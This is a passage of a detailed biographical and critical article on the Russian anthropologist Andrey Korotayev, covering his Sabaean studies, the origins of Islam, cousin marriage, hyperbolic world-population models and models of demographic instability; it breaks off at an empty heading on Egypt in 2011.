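# Andrey Korotayev: Career, Collaborations and Main Works

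## Training in Moscow and Manchester and the study of ancient Yemen, to 1999

Andrey Korotayev (born in Moscow in 1961) is a Russian anthropologist and historian who directs the Centre for Stability and Risk Analysis at HSE University in Moscow. He trained as a specialist in ancient Yemen, and his first books are about its inscriptions. After 2000 he turned to statistical comparisons of many societies, and then to mathematical models of world population, political unrest and the growth of complexity on Earth. Much of that later work belongs to two young fields, cliodynamics and Big History. Cliodynamics is the study of history with mathematical models tested against quantitative data. Big History treats the history of the cosmos, life and humankind as one continuous process. In his research on ancient Yemen, Korotayev was already working by counting and arguing about the general course of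 social evolution.

Korotayev graduated in history from Moscow State University in 1984 and has worked since 1989 at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Soviet (now Russian) Academy of Sciences. In 1990 he became a Candidate of Sciences with a thesis on clan organization in Sabaean society. He then earned a doctorate from the University of Manchester with a thesis on the political organization of the Sabaean cultural area. HSE University's staff page, *Andrey Korotayev*, dates the doctorate to 1993, while the CV on Óbuda University's *Dr. habil Andrey Korotayev, PhD* gives 1994.

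Russia has two research degrees where Britain has one. The Candidate of Sciences corresponds to a PhD and allows its holder to rise to associate professor. The Doctor of Sciences is a higher qualification, closer to the German habilitation, which is how the Óbuda CV translates it. Korotayev received his Doctor of Sciences from the Institute of Oriental Studies in 1998.

### Counting in the inscriptions

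Saba was a kingdom around the town of Marib, on the desert edge of Yemen, and Sabaic is the language of its inscriptions. Many highland peoples also wrote in Sabaic but did not call themselves Sabaeans. *Apologia for 'the Sabaean cultural-political area'* (Korotayev 1994) therefore defends the rather clumsy term in its title, which covers everyone in the region and reserves "Sabaean" in the strict sense for the people of Saba.

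More than ten thousand inscriptions survive from ancient South Arabia. Few are legal texts, and none is a decree announcing a reform, as the St Petersburg epigrapher Serge Frantsouzoff (2002) points out in *The Political Development of the South Arabian-Ethiopian Civilization*, a survey in Russian. Historians have to infer political changes from their results, and they know even the union of Saba with its southern rival Himyar, late in the third century AD, only from indirect evidence. The inscriptions are also extremely formulaic, and nearly all are in the third person. This makes them harder to use for most purposes but helps with counting, because changes in wording are easy to see when the formula stays much the same for a thousand years.

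Korotayev's *Ancient Yemen* (1995) traces general trends in the Sabaic language and Sabaean culture. *Pre-Islamic Yemen* (1996) covers social and political organization in the second and third centuries AD, and a Russian monograph, *Sabaean Studies* (1997), covers the evolution of the whole area. In *Individual and collective concerns of the Sabaeans* (1998), he quantitatively analyzed the texts that worshippers set up when they dedicated something to a god.

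One of these tests, from the third chapter of *Ancient Yemen*, compares two Sabaic possessive endings, -hw ("his") and -hmw ("their"). Korotayev collects the inscriptions whose authors mention land, fields or vineyards, notes the ending, and sorts the results by period. In the Ancient Period (the first millennium BC), the head of an extended family calls such property "his", but in the Middle Period (the first to fourth centuries AD) it is "their" property. The later inscriptions might use the plural simply because they have more authors, such as several brothers, so the texts that matter are those that one man set up alone. These also use -hmw. In *The Chiefdom*, an English article first published in 2000, Korotayev reports this result without percentages, writing that "his" land "almost never" occurs.

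He infers that ownership had passed from the head of the family to the whole lineage, and calls this a certain democratization of the lineage. The title qayl, which the chiefs of the highland communities bore, also shifted from belonging mainly to individuals in the Ancient Period to belonging mainly to whole clans in the Middle Period. This second change happened in the Sabaean north but not in the Himyarite south, so a fashion common to all South Arabian scribes is unlikely to explain it, though a northern fashion would produce the same counts. Family heads may also have kept running their vineyards as before, even after they began to write "their" instead of "his".

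### From chiefdom to tribe

Korotayev made his larger argument in *From Chiefdom to Tribe?* (1996), the Russian article on which *The Chiefdom* was based. He argues that in the second and third centuries AD, north-east Yemen had a weak state at its centre surrounded by strong chiefdoms, and that some centuries into the Islamic era it had a somewhat stronger state surrounded by tribes. A chiefdom is a polity of several communities under a hereditary chief, simpler than a state. Korotayev defines a tribe as a lasting union of communities whose leaders have no formal power over the members and must get their agreement to each undertaking. He coined the word "multipolity" for both arrangements, because each joined different kinds of polity into one closely knit system.

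The contrast between qayls and shaykhs is the best-documented part of the case. Middle Sabaean inscriptions describe qayls and commoners as lords and subjects, using the same pair of words as for king and subject or god and worshipper. Commoners prayed for their lords' favour, and sometimes for protection from their anger. The shaykh of a North Yemeni tribe, as the British anthropologist Paul Dresch described him in the 1980s, gets no power over his tribesmen from his office. He has power only as long as he keeps intervening successfully in their affairs.

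This order of events matters outside Yemen because it reverses part of the most popular scheme of social evolution. That scheme, which the American anthropologist Elman Service did much to establish, runs from band to tribe to chiefdom to state, so a chiefdom that becomes a tribe has regressed. Korotayev denies that north-east Yemen regressed, partly because of the size of its tribes. Timothy Earle, an authority on chiefdoms, defines them as organizing populations in the thousands. An average North Yemeni tribe has 20,000 to 30,000 members, and the confederation of Hashid unites seven tribes, or some 140,000 to 210,000 people. The tribes also protected a population of barbers, butchers, weavers and merchants who stood outside the tribe and below it. Anyone who wronged one of these "weak" people often had to pay four times the usual compensation. Such a society had elaborate rules, and it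 was not especially equal if one counts the people outside the tribe.

The arithmetic shows that the tribes were at least as complex as the chiefdoms only if complexity means the number of people who manage to coordinate their affairs. By levels of command, the highlands became less complex, because they lost a level when the qayls went. The figures for Hashid also come from modern ethnography, so they do not measure the tribes that replaced the chiefdoms a thousand years earlier. In the Russian article, Korotayev acknowledged that the tribe, as an alternative to the state, had rather limited potential for further evolution.

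The American anthropologist Morton Fried had already argued in the 1960s that tribes are a late form, which arises when existing states push loosely connected communities to organise. Korotayev agrees that tribes are late but denies that they arise only in this way. The Yemeni communities already had a clear structure before they became tribes, and he dates the start of their drift towards equality to around the end of the first millennium BC, based on his reading of the words "his" and "their".

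He adds several causes to that internal trend. The old Yemeni community defined itself by territory, and a man's inscription gave his own name, his group's name and at most his father's. The tribes of northern Arabia defined themselves by descent, and under Islam a good Arab pedigree brought standing, so the Yemenis worked out pedigrees. Korotayev thinks the Arabs accepted these less because they were convincing than because Yemenis made up a large part of the conquering armies and no faction could risk offending them. The change had started before Islam, since an inscription of 499 or 504 uses for the people of Marib a word that Sabaic otherwise kept for Arab kin-based tribes. Meanwhile the state in the northern highlands decayed, and farmers had to defend themselves. Their land was dry, rugged and poor, so it would have been expensive to conquer and yielded little tax. Korotayev thinks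 a landlord class living off it would have ruined it.

Land tenure fits the trend toward democratization less neatly. Under the tribes, land passed from the lineage to its individual adult members. Korotayev calls this a further democratization, although the earlier step had made property more collective and this one made it more individual. His reading is fair, since each step gave more people a claim to the land, but it means he could have counted a move in either direction as evidence for the trend. He also describes the farmers' struggle for higher status as mostly quiet and seldom recorded in the historical sources. That may well be true, but it leaves little evidence of the struggle for the period between the inscriptions, which stop before Islam, and the ethnography, which begins in modern times.

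Specialists have accepted the outline more readily than some of the readings. Dresch, who worked from different material, thought that Upper Yemen in the tenth century may have been passing from a quasi-feudal system to a tribal one, the same direction of change that Korotayev describes. Christian Robin, the leading French student of these inscriptions, had already noted that the qayls stood far above any modern shaykh. But Robin, the Russian historian Mikhail Piotrovskiy and the French ethnographer Joseph Chelhod gave the influence of the northern Arab tribes more weight than Korotayev does, and he thinks they underrate the region's own development. His sharpest disagreement is with R. B. Serjeant, who held that Arabian institutions had hardly changed from the earliest historical times until the discovery of oil. If Korotayev is right, north-east Yemen went through two upheavals in that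 time, since the strong early Sabaean state had earlier given way to the weak state with its chiefdoms. He repeated this account almost unchanged in *Evolution of Sociopolitical Institutions in North-East Yemen* (2020).

Frantsouzoff gives the fullest independent assessment. He adopts Korotayev's division of South Arabian history into periods and agrees that chiefdoms turned into tribes and that this was not a regression. He adds a case of his own, the oasis of Raybun in Hadramawt, where a literate temple society lasted seven or eight centuries without a state. For the chiefdoms and tribes, however, he cites Korotayev's own publications, so he endorses the claim without testing it himself. He finds the 1997 monograph narrower than its title suggests, since it is mostly about social organization in the first three centuries AD.

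Korotayev published a new translation of RES 3566, a long inscription from the kingdom of Qataban about a quarrel at about the end of the first century BC. Part of the council of elders, with other citizens, had met twice in temples and issued edicts without the king's consent, which the king annulled before 52 witnesses. Korotayev interpreted the affair as an attempt at a kind of constitutional monarchy. Frantsouzoff uses the translation but rejects this interpretation, calling the term extremely unfortunate for antiquity. He thinks the elders were more likely defending old custom against a king who was gathering new powers. He also doubts the translation of one key word as "landowners" and proposes "popular assembly". Frantsouzoff still used the phrase "cultural-political area", with credit to Korotayev, in an article on a Sabaean goddess in *Written Monuments of the Orient* (2026).

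### The origins of Islam

Rulers also disappeared further north in Arabia, and more quickly. In *Origins of Islam*, Korotayev, Klimenko and Proussakov (1999) tried to explain why. Vladimir Klimenko brought knowledge of climate history, having published on the temperature of the northern hemisphere over the last 11,000 years.

Korotayev and his co-authors start by asking why Arabia's kingdoms collapsed before Islam. In the 540s Yemen seemed to be in good order. Its king, Abraha, repaired the great dam at Marib and campaigned in central Arabia. The last dated Sabaic inscription is most probably from 559 or 560, and nothing follows it until Islam. In about 570 the Persian king sent a few hundred convicts to Yemen because he thought the expedition too risky for regular troops, and with local help they overthrew the dynasty. The rest of Arabia changed as much. Early in the sixth century, most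 of it was controlled by the Yemeni empire, its vassal Kinda in the centre, and the Lakhmids and Ghassanids, who depended on Persia and Byzantium. By the time Muhammad began to preach, early in the seventh century, all four kingdoms had gone and free tribes had replaced most of the chiefdoms. Korotayev and his co-authors argue that the states decayed and the tribes grew stronger, whereas Soviet scholars had long explained Islam by the decay of the tribes and the birth of the state.

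Their explanation begins with volcanic eruptions, which throw sulphur into the atmosphere, where it blocks part of the sunlight and cools the surface. Some regions then get drought and others floods, and epidemics may follow. Arabian kings still demanded taxes in lean years, which made them a danger to people who could not feed their children. Tribes drove off or killed such kings, and after decades of this fighting they considered it dishonourable to submit to any king. The tribes still had to deal with each other, and they relied on sanctuaries, where they used the pilgrim fairs to trade, handle debts and ransoms, and settle feuds. In the area of the four main sanctuaries, including Mecca, Korotayev and his colleagues find almost no serious intertribal war between the 590s and the first clashes with the Muslims.

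A prophet fitted this situation because he offered an authority above the tribe that was not a king's, and a tribe could obey God without losing its honour. Arabia had an old tradition of prophecy and a newer monotheism centred on a god called Rahman, "the Merciful". When the two merged, several prophets appeared, of whom Muhammad was by far the most successful. In *5/FOSS, GILLS AND THE 6TH CENTURY AD WORLD SYSTEM CRISIS* (1996), a message to a mailing list of world-systems scholars, Korotayev had suggested why Muhammad did better in Yathrib, later Medina, than in Mecca. Mecca had already found a working substitute for kings and had little room for a prophet, while Yathrib had been less successful in finding such a substitute.

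Korotayev and his co-authors rely on the "Days of the Arabs", a body of stories about pre-Islamic battles, as evidence for the revolts. In the Day of Hujr, the tribe of Asad refuses to pay its yearly tax and beats the collectors while the king is away. The king is eventually killed and his kingdom falls. In another story, a chief collecting tax in a lean year shoves an old woman whose payment displeases him, and a war follows. Such stories show what Arabs resented about kings, but they survive in the works of Muslim compilers who wrote centuries later, for readers who enjoyed stories of proud men being humbled. The chronology is also a problem, because Korotayev and his co-authors date one of their examples, the forty-year war of al-Basus, to about 490–530, which means it ended a generation before the collapse in Yemen.

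The physical evidence has a similar weakness. Korotayev and his co-authors rely largely on the fact that eruptions and bad climate across the world, a crisis in Byzantium and a collapse in Arabia all happened in the same century. They grant that earthquakes could not have brought down the northern kingdoms, and they mainly blame drought. For Yemen itself, their best evidence of a catastrophe is the lack of inscriptions after 560, which also makes it impossible to trace how the catastrophe unfolded.

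Later research has strengthened the case Korotayev and his colleagues made about drought. A study in *Science* by University of Basel scientists has since linked extreme drought to the decline of Himyar. The popular history site Ancient Origins presented it as the first publication on the role of climate in the spread of Islam, although Korotayev and his colleagues had made drought their main cause more than twenty years earlier. Korotayev returned to the argument in *Sixth Century Global Climatic Disaster, the Origins of Islam*, which treats the Arabian crisis as part of a worldwide disaster. Evidence of a dry century in Yemen makes the lean years more credible, but the link between those years and the deaths of kings still depends on the stories.

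## Comparative anthropology and the model of world population, 2000 to 2006

In 2000 Korotayev became a professor at the Russian State University for the Humanities in Moscow and director of its Anthropology of the East centre. He stayed at the Institute of Oriental Studies and was also a senior researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Institute for African Studies. He joined HSE University in 2001, ran an Anthropology of the East programme there until 2003, and spent 2003–2004 as a visiting member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. After tracing a thousand years of history in one region of Yemen, he turned to comparing large samples of societies, and by 2006 he was modelling world population.

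### Marriage to the father's brother's daughter

Cross-cultural studies test hypotheses statistically on samples of many societies. Many use the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database in which the American anthropologist George Peter Murdock and his successors coded the customs of more than a thousand peoples. In a 2000 article, Korotayev used it to study marriage between a man and his father's brother's daughter, who belong to the same lineage. Many peoples allow cousins to marry, but usually the cousins are the children of a brother and a sister and so belong to different lineages. Only a few dozen peoples prefer marriage with a father's brother's daughter. Most of them are Muslims in North Africa and western and central Asia, so anthropologists had long connected the custom with Islam.

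Korotayev's first test showed no connection. When he checked the individual cases, he found the Ainu of Japan, the Ossetians and the Cantonese listed as having the custom. The Ainu and Ossetians could never have practised it, so the data had been miscoded. He then found that Islam did predict the custom, and that an even better predictor was whether an area had belonged to the Umayyad Caliphate, the Arab empire of the seventh and eighth centuries, and had stayed Muslim, which excludes Spain.

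*Afrasian Instability Zone and Its Historical Background* (Korotayev, Issaev and colleagues, 2016) restates his explanation, which begins with inheritance. Islamic law gives a daughter half a son's share of all property, including land. Among plough farmers whose daughters marry into other villages, some land would pass to the daughters' husbands in every generation, and a family's single large holding would soon be broken up. If a daughter marries her father's brother's son, the land stays in the family.

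Korotayev does not think this motive was enough. Most languages have one word for a sister and a father's brother's daughter, and most peoples regard marriage with either as incest. Most Muslim societies south of the Sahara have not adopted the custom, although it would bring them the same advantage. He argues that the prestige of the Arabs overcame the taboo in the Caliphate. The Arabs dominated it until about 750, and converts who wanted full standing copied their customs, much as the Yemenis had worked out Arab pedigrees for themselves. The Arabs had the custom before Islam. Korotayev and his colleagues trace it to Syria and Palestine, and suggest that it reached Arabia with Judaism between the fourth and sixth centuries. This last suggestion is the most speculative, since it depends largely on the prestige of one Judaized clan, Kinda.

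Dozens of peoples who took a custom from one source are not dozens of independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem and usually treat it as a nuisance to remove. Korotayev accepts that much of his correlation comes from shared history and makes that history the explanation. His approach fits the complaint in *Political Centralization and Communal Complexity in Cross-Cultural and Historical Perspective* that comparative research is too often "correlation hunting" and ignores the rest of what a table contains. But the Caliphate is only one case. It also covered mostly dry country with many herders, so a correlation with its borders cannot separate the effect of Arab prestige from that of a way of life its peoples shared.

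Bell (2004), in *Evolution of Middle Eastern Social Structures*, accepts the finding about the Caliphate but traces the custom's origin to herding. Among the Bedouin, a man has a right to his uncle's daughter, which other people will help him enforce, and he must be compensated if he gives her up. Bedouin groups needed sons to fight for their camels and pastures. Strong groups could get camels by raiding, so they had little reason to exchange a daughter's fertility for more. Bell's argument does not depend on farmland or Islamic law. It is compatible with Korotayev's account of how the custom spread, because the Arabs and their farming converts may have had different reasons for it. Evans (2023), in *Cousin Marriage & Islam*, presents Korotayev's hypothesis as one about daughters' inheritance and lists Arabization among the alternatives, but in Korotayev's account the two work together.

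*World Religions and Social Evolution of the Old World Oikumene Civilizations* (2004) extends the approach to the other major religions. Researchers in Murdock's tradition had accounted for shared history mainly by language family, and Korotayev added religion as a variable. In related work he argued that deep Christianization did more than states, classes or markets to break up lineages in Europe. Since communities with strong lineages tend to be less democratic, he suggested that the Church had unintentionally helped modern democracy. Christian Europe, like the Caliphate, is one connected region, so Galton's problem affects this argument too.

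### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

N = C/(t₀ − t)

Here N is the population, t is the year, and C and t₀ are constants. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. This is called hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues put t₀ at Friday, 13 November 2026, choosing von Foerster's birthday as a joke. But they argued that the pattern had to break well before then. It soon did, since the growth rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in 1962. The world population on 13 November 2026 was a little over eight billion.

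Korotayev took up the equation with Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, and the three published *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* in 2006. One volume, *Compact Macromodels of the World System Growth*, explains the long trend, and another, *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends*, adds cycles of population and war. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) presents the core of the argument as an article. Khaltourina also worked with Korotayev on Russia's high death rates after the Soviet collapse. They linked these to alcohol and argued for policies to reduce the drinking of spirits.

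The simplest version needs two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: population rises to whatever number the technology of the time can feed. If T is the level of technology, then

N = aT

The second is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology grows by a larger percentage when there are more people:

dT/dt = bNT

If N = aT, then population grows a times as fast as technology, so dN/dt = a × bNT. Since aT is the same thing as N, this becomes

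dN/dt = bN²

Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives 1/N = b(t₀ − t), which is von Foerster's equation with C = 1/b.

If population grows from 10 million to 100 million, there are ten times as many inventors, so technology grows ten times as fast in percentage terms. The level of technology is also ten times as high, because it already feeds ten times as many people, so the yearly increase is a hundred times as large. Under this hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, rather than the same time as under exponential growth.

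Korotayev and Malkov fitted the curve to the British economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973. They obtained C = 163,158.78, with population in millions, and t₀ = 2014. The table compares the results for three dates with estimates. The estimate for 1693 comes from the physicist Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Calculation | Curve | Estimate |
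|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163,158.78 / 2013 | 81 million | 231 million (Maddison) |
| 1693 | 163,158.78 / 321 | 508 million | 580 million (Yakovenko) |
| 1960 | 163,158.78 / 54 | 3.02 billion | about 3 billion |

The curve fits very well for 1960, is somewhat low for 1693, and gives about a third of Maddison's figure for the year 1. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is still 0.9991 because the fit minimizes errors in absolute numbers. Missing 150 million people in antiquity has little effect on R² when the later figures run into billions.

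Korotayev and Malkov also tried a rival curve for population, with (2065 − t)² in the denominator. It has an R² of 0.9963, but it gives fewer than 8 million people for the year 1. Their preferred curve for world GDP has an R² of 0.9986 and does almost as badly for the year 1, giving about $4.4 billion against Maddison's $102.5 billion. An R² above 0.99 therefore shows that a curve follows the last two centuries or so, but is very weak evidence that it follows the eighteen before them.

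### What Korotayev and his co-authors added

Korotayev and Malkov acknowledge that most of the derivation came from earlier work. The economist Simon Kuznets had suggested in 1960 that more people would mean faster invention. The political scientist Rein Taagepera connected population and technology in the 1970s, and the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza worked on the hyperbola in the 1990s. Michael Kremer, an American economist, combined the Malthusian and Kuznetsian assumptions in 1993 and derived dN/dt = bN² from them. Von Foerster's own explanation had been vaguer. He proposed that people who communicate can act as one player in a game against nature, so a larger population does better.

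What Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina added was a version that could be checked against economic data. Nobody has a long series of measurements of "technology". They replaced it with surplus, S, the amount that the average person produces above the minimum m needed to keep the population constant:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

A larger surplus makes population grow faster, and a larger population makes the surplus grow faster. (The constants a and b have new values here.) World GDP is then mN + SN. If S rises in proportion to N, SN rises with the square of N, which would explain why GDP grew even faster than population. Korotayev and Malkov started the equations in the year 1 and reported an R² of 0.9986 for GDP up to 1973. But with the printed constants, the equations reach infinity at about 1600, so at least one of the printed values must be wrong.

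The ancient data are a more serious problem. Maddison's estimates imply an income of $444.225 a head in the year 1, in 1990 international dollars. Korotayev and Malkov set the subsistence level, m, at $440, which leaves a surplus of $4.225. Maddison put subsistence at $400, and they added a tenth because complex societies also have to maintain roads, courts and armies. That is a sensible reason for a higher figure, but Maddison's figure would have given a surplus of about $44, ten times as large. Nobody knows incomes in the year 1 to within one per cent, so the model's initial surplus is little more than a guess.

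Their check on the link between population growth and surplus growth has an R² of 0.92, but it uses only eight intervals, the first a thousand years long. In *Models of the World human population growth*, the physicist Golosovsky (2018) finds that surplus grew faster than population rather than in proportion to it. Golosovsky also argues that the two equations should hold only while the surplus is small compared with subsistence, that is, until about 1870. A modified version, which limits population to what output can support, follows the data to about 1960 and keeps population finite.

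### Literacy and the end of the acceleration

Both versions so far would have population accelerate until t₀. To describe what happened after the 1970s, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina added the literate share of the population, l, which runs from 0 to 1. In Golosovsky's notation the equation for population becomes

dN/dt = rNS(1 − l)

and literacy follows

dl/dt = aSl(1 − l)

When hardly anyone can read, 1 − l is close to 1 and population growth accelerates as before. The growing surplus raises literacy. As l approaches 1, 1 − l approaches zero and population levels off. The growth rate of surplus per head is still proportional to population, which is now constant, so the economy settles into ordinary exponential growth.

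The model includes literacy because educated women have fewer children. At low incomes, more output per head brings better food and sanitation, so death rates fall and population grows faster. Above roughly $3,000 a head, birth rates fall faster than death rates, and growth slows. In Korotayev and Malkov's figures, the correlation between surplus and population growth was 0.96 between the years 1 and 1973, and −0.995 in the data for 1994–2002. But pensions, contraception and city life spread along with schools, so the literacy term may be a proxy for all of them.

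The equation also cannot produce a shrinking population, because 1 − l never falls below zero. Countries such as Japan have nearly full literacy and fewer people every year. Golosovsky also points out that the growth rate of the surplus peaked in the 1960s, at about the same time as that of population, and then fell, while in the model the surplus's growth rate only levels off. He thinks such a sharp, simultaneous turn looks more like a phase transition, such as water freezing, than like one influence gradually overtaking another. His evidence for this is thin, since it includes the growing share of Europeans who lived in the European Union or its predecessors.

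### One world population before 1492

Historians had a more basic objection to all these models. The equations added up inventors in China and Tasmania, even though an invention in China could not help anyone in Tasmania. A Russian social scientist had reviewed Kapitza's work under the title "Demographic Adventures of a Physicist", and Korotayev and Malkov thought such critics had good grounds. They answered the objection with the World System, a network of societies linked by the spread of innovations. Korotayev dates it from the ninth millennium BC, when farming began in West Asia.

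Immanuel Wallerstein, the American sociologist who founded world-systems analysis, used trade in bulk goods as the test of a world-system and dated the modern one to the sixteenth century. The silk that reached Rome from China did not meet this test because it was a luxury. Korotayev requires only that knowledge travelled between regions. Wheat, cattle, the wheel, bronze and iron all spread across Eurasia and North Africa, and ironworking took only a few centuries. By the end of the first millennium BC, a belt of similar societies with ploughs, cavalry and bureaucracies stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Korotayev also defines the core of the system as the region that gives the most innovations relative to those it receives, whereas Wallerstein's school defined it as the region that exploited the others.

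This is a good answer for Tasmania, which had about 4,000 people and hardly affects the total, but less so for the Americas, which had many more people and developed farming and cities on their own. In the equation, every inventor also immediately affects the whole population, whereas many inventions took centuries or millennia to cross Eurasia. Korotayev and Malkov treat the hyperbola as a sign that the world formed a system, so it cannot also be independent support for a model that assumes this. The spread of crops and metals is better evidence that such a system existed.

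Korotayev and his coauthors hoped that the largest social system would have the simplest laws, just as a gas is easier to predict than a few of its molecules. They therefore began with the world as a whole, whereas researchers usually start with simple societies and move to complex ones. Korotayev later extended the model's hyperbolic curve to the whole history of life on Earth.

### Other explanations for the same curve

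Yakovenko used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits them. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC and then slowly accelerated, on a course that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 population followed a hyperbola with t₀ = 2030. This explains why Korotayev and Malkov's curve gives too few people for the year 1, since it extends the steep modern trend back into centuries when growth was slower. If Yakovenko is right, the number of potential inventors cannot explain the acceleration by itself, because something else changed around 1700. But the figures before 1800 are reconstructions, so the exact date of the break is uncertain.

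Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels and describes it with two linked equations. They have the same form as Korotayev and Malkov's, but with atmospheric carbon dioxide in place of surplus. They fit equally well because carbon dioxide also rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Many other quantities that grew with population would presumably fit too. Yakovenko also expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations puts the peak in the 2080s.

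Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the hyperbola without technology or fuel. They assume that population grows with the number of possible pairs of people, which is about N²/2. This is hard to believe as an account of births, since couples do not have more children because there are more strangers in the world. But it leads to the same equation, dN/dt = bN², so we cannot choose between the explanations from the curve alone. Bellina and colleagues also show that the infinity disappears when the model uses discrete time steps, and that t₀ depends heavily on where the data stop. Data up to the year 800, in Charlemagne's time, would have put t₀ 300 years ahead, while data up to Napoleon's time would have put it 30 years ahead.

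Better evidence for the mechanism would come from places that could not borrow technology from each other. In 1993 Kremer had looked for such evidence in regions that rising seas cut off at the end of the last ice age. The Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology by 1500, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, but four regions are a very small sample. They also differed in plants, animals and climate, as well as in the number of inventors.

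## Work with Turchin and Grinin on instability and world history, 2006 to 2026

Korotayev's population model describes growth over thousands of years. Over shorter periods populations also shrank, sometimes by half within a lifetime, and often during civil wars. In 2006 he and Peter Turchin published a study of these swings. Turchin, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut, had studied cycles in insect populations before he turned to history and coined the word "cliodynamics".

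### Population and war

Malthus counted war among the consequences of overpopulation, and many anthropologists agreed until statistical evidence seemed to contradict this view. The American archaeologist Lawrence Keeley compared societies around the world and found no significant link between population density and warfare. Turchin and Korotayev (2006), in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*, repeated the test on a standard sample and found a near-zero correlation of 0.04. Case studies of early Korea and south-west Iran seemed to be even stronger evidence against Malthus, because fighting there was intense when the population was falling.

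Turchin and Korotayev argue that this is what we should expect if population and war affect each other with a delay. A pair of simple curves shows why. Let N be population and W the intensity of war, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

N = sin t and W = −cos t

If population is N = sin t and war is W = −cos t, both measured from their averages, their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. But dW/dt = N and dN/dt = −W, so war grows whenever population is above average, and population falls whenever war is above average. Each variable completely determines how the other changes, even though a plot of one against the other is a circle. War peaks a quarter of a cycle after population, when population is already falling, as in Korea and Iran. Turchin and Korotayev's own example is a caterpillar in the Swiss Alps and the wasps that kill it, whose numbers follow the caterpillar's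 with a two-year lag.

In their model of societies without a state, twice as many people send out twice as many foraging parties, and each party meets twice as many others. Hostile encounters therefore rise with the square of the population:

dW/dt = aN² − bW

The term bW stands for people tiring of war and forgiving old injuries. For farming states they subtract another term, αS, where S is the state's accumulated wealth, which it can use to keep the peace. Tax revenue grows with population at first, but each additional peasant produces less than the one before, while spending on soldiers and officials keeps rising. Eventually the state uses up its reserves and cannot pay its army. Civil war then kills people and drives farmers off exposed land, until the population is small enough for the state to recover. A full cycle takes one to three centuries.

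They tested this on four historical records, predicting population and unrest from the values of both thirty years earlier. They also fitted the equations to each half of every record in turn and used them to predict the other half. The last two columns give the correlations between those predictions and the data.

| Case | R², population | R², unrest | Predictions, population | Predictions, unrest |
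|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1450–1800 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 and 0.96 | 0.92 and 0.41 |
| Han China, 200 BC–AD 300 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.86 and 0.52 | 0.86 and 0.79 |
| Tang China, 600–1000 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 and 0.84 | 0.80 and 0.94 |
| Roman Empire | not fitted | 0.63 | not fitted | 0.66 and not significant |

The old and new tests give different results for Han China. Population explains 9 per cent of the variation in the level of internal war, with a slightly negative slope, but 72 per cent of the variation in how fast it grew or subsided.

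The R² values look stronger than they are, because a country's population usually resembles what it was a generation earlier, whatever happens in between. Adding the other variable significantly improved all seven regressions, which is the more relevant result. But ordinary tests overstate the significance of the English result, because Turchin and Korotayev had smoothed the yearly record of rebellions with a fifty-year bandwidth, so neighbouring values share much of the same data. They addressed this by predicting one half of the record from the other. This is a good solution, but half of the English record is only 175 years, about the length of a single cycle.

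They also chose cases that outsiders disturbed relatively little, namely an island and two huge empires. Medieval England fitted the model less well because of the Black Death and the wars in France. Ciupe, Cole and Kohler found the same limit when they tried the model on south-west Colorado between 600 and 1300. It fitted well while the area was more or less closed, and poorly from about 1000 to 1200, when the regional system centred on Chaco spread into the area and then collapsed.

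### A trap at the escape from the trap

In the Malthusian trap, population growth absorbs every gain in output, so living standards do not rise for long. China's output nearly tripled between 1700 and 1850, but its population more than quadrupled, and the Taiping Rebellion followed. In *A Trap at the Escape from the Trap?* (2011), Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues ask why countries escaping the trap also have uprisings. Iran's food supply rose from 1,800 calories per person per day in 1960 to more than 2,500 in 1979, the year of its revolution. Syria's reached a record 3,100 in 1982, when the army crushed a rebellion in Hama.

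Food supplies rose in most developing countries in those decades, so an uprising almost anywhere would have coincided with better diets. Korotayev and his colleagues propose a more informative explanation, in which better food and medicine save children first. Where women have six or seven children, five or six now survive to adulthood instead of two or three, and birth rates take many years to fall. About twenty years later, this unusually large generation, known as a youth bulge, looks for work. Farms need fewer workers as they become more productive, so many of the young move to cities, where they find bad jobs or none and live close to the centres of power.

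To test this, Korotayev and his colleagues compared the fastest five-year growth in each country's young urban population with deaths in internal conflicts between 1960 and 2005.

| Fastest five-year growth | Countries | Under 500 deaths | 500 to 100,000 deaths | Over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 9 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 15–20% | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 20–30% | 26 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
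| 30–45% | 53 | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Over 45% | 35 | 0% | 53% | 47% |

The gradient is steep, and all 35 countries in the last row had a major conflict. But many of these countries were also poor and newly independent, and the table does not separate those causes from the number of young people. It also does not show whether the urban growth came before the fighting. War drives villagers into towns, so the fighting may have caused some of that growth.

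The forecast for Africa can be partly checked against later events. Korotayev and his colleagues put Niger at the top of their list, with very high risk in 2021–2030, and Burkina Faso and Kenya in the next group for the same years. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, Niger had one in 2023, and Kenya had deadly protests in 2024. But they rated the risk in Mali and Sudan as low, and both have since had devastating wars. They had warned that a low rating did not guarantee peace, because demography is only one cause of conflict. The warning is reasonable, but it means that only a calm country with a high rating can count against the forecast. Malawi, second on the list with its risk in 2011–2020, was such a country, because it had protests but no civil war.

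### Egypt in 2011

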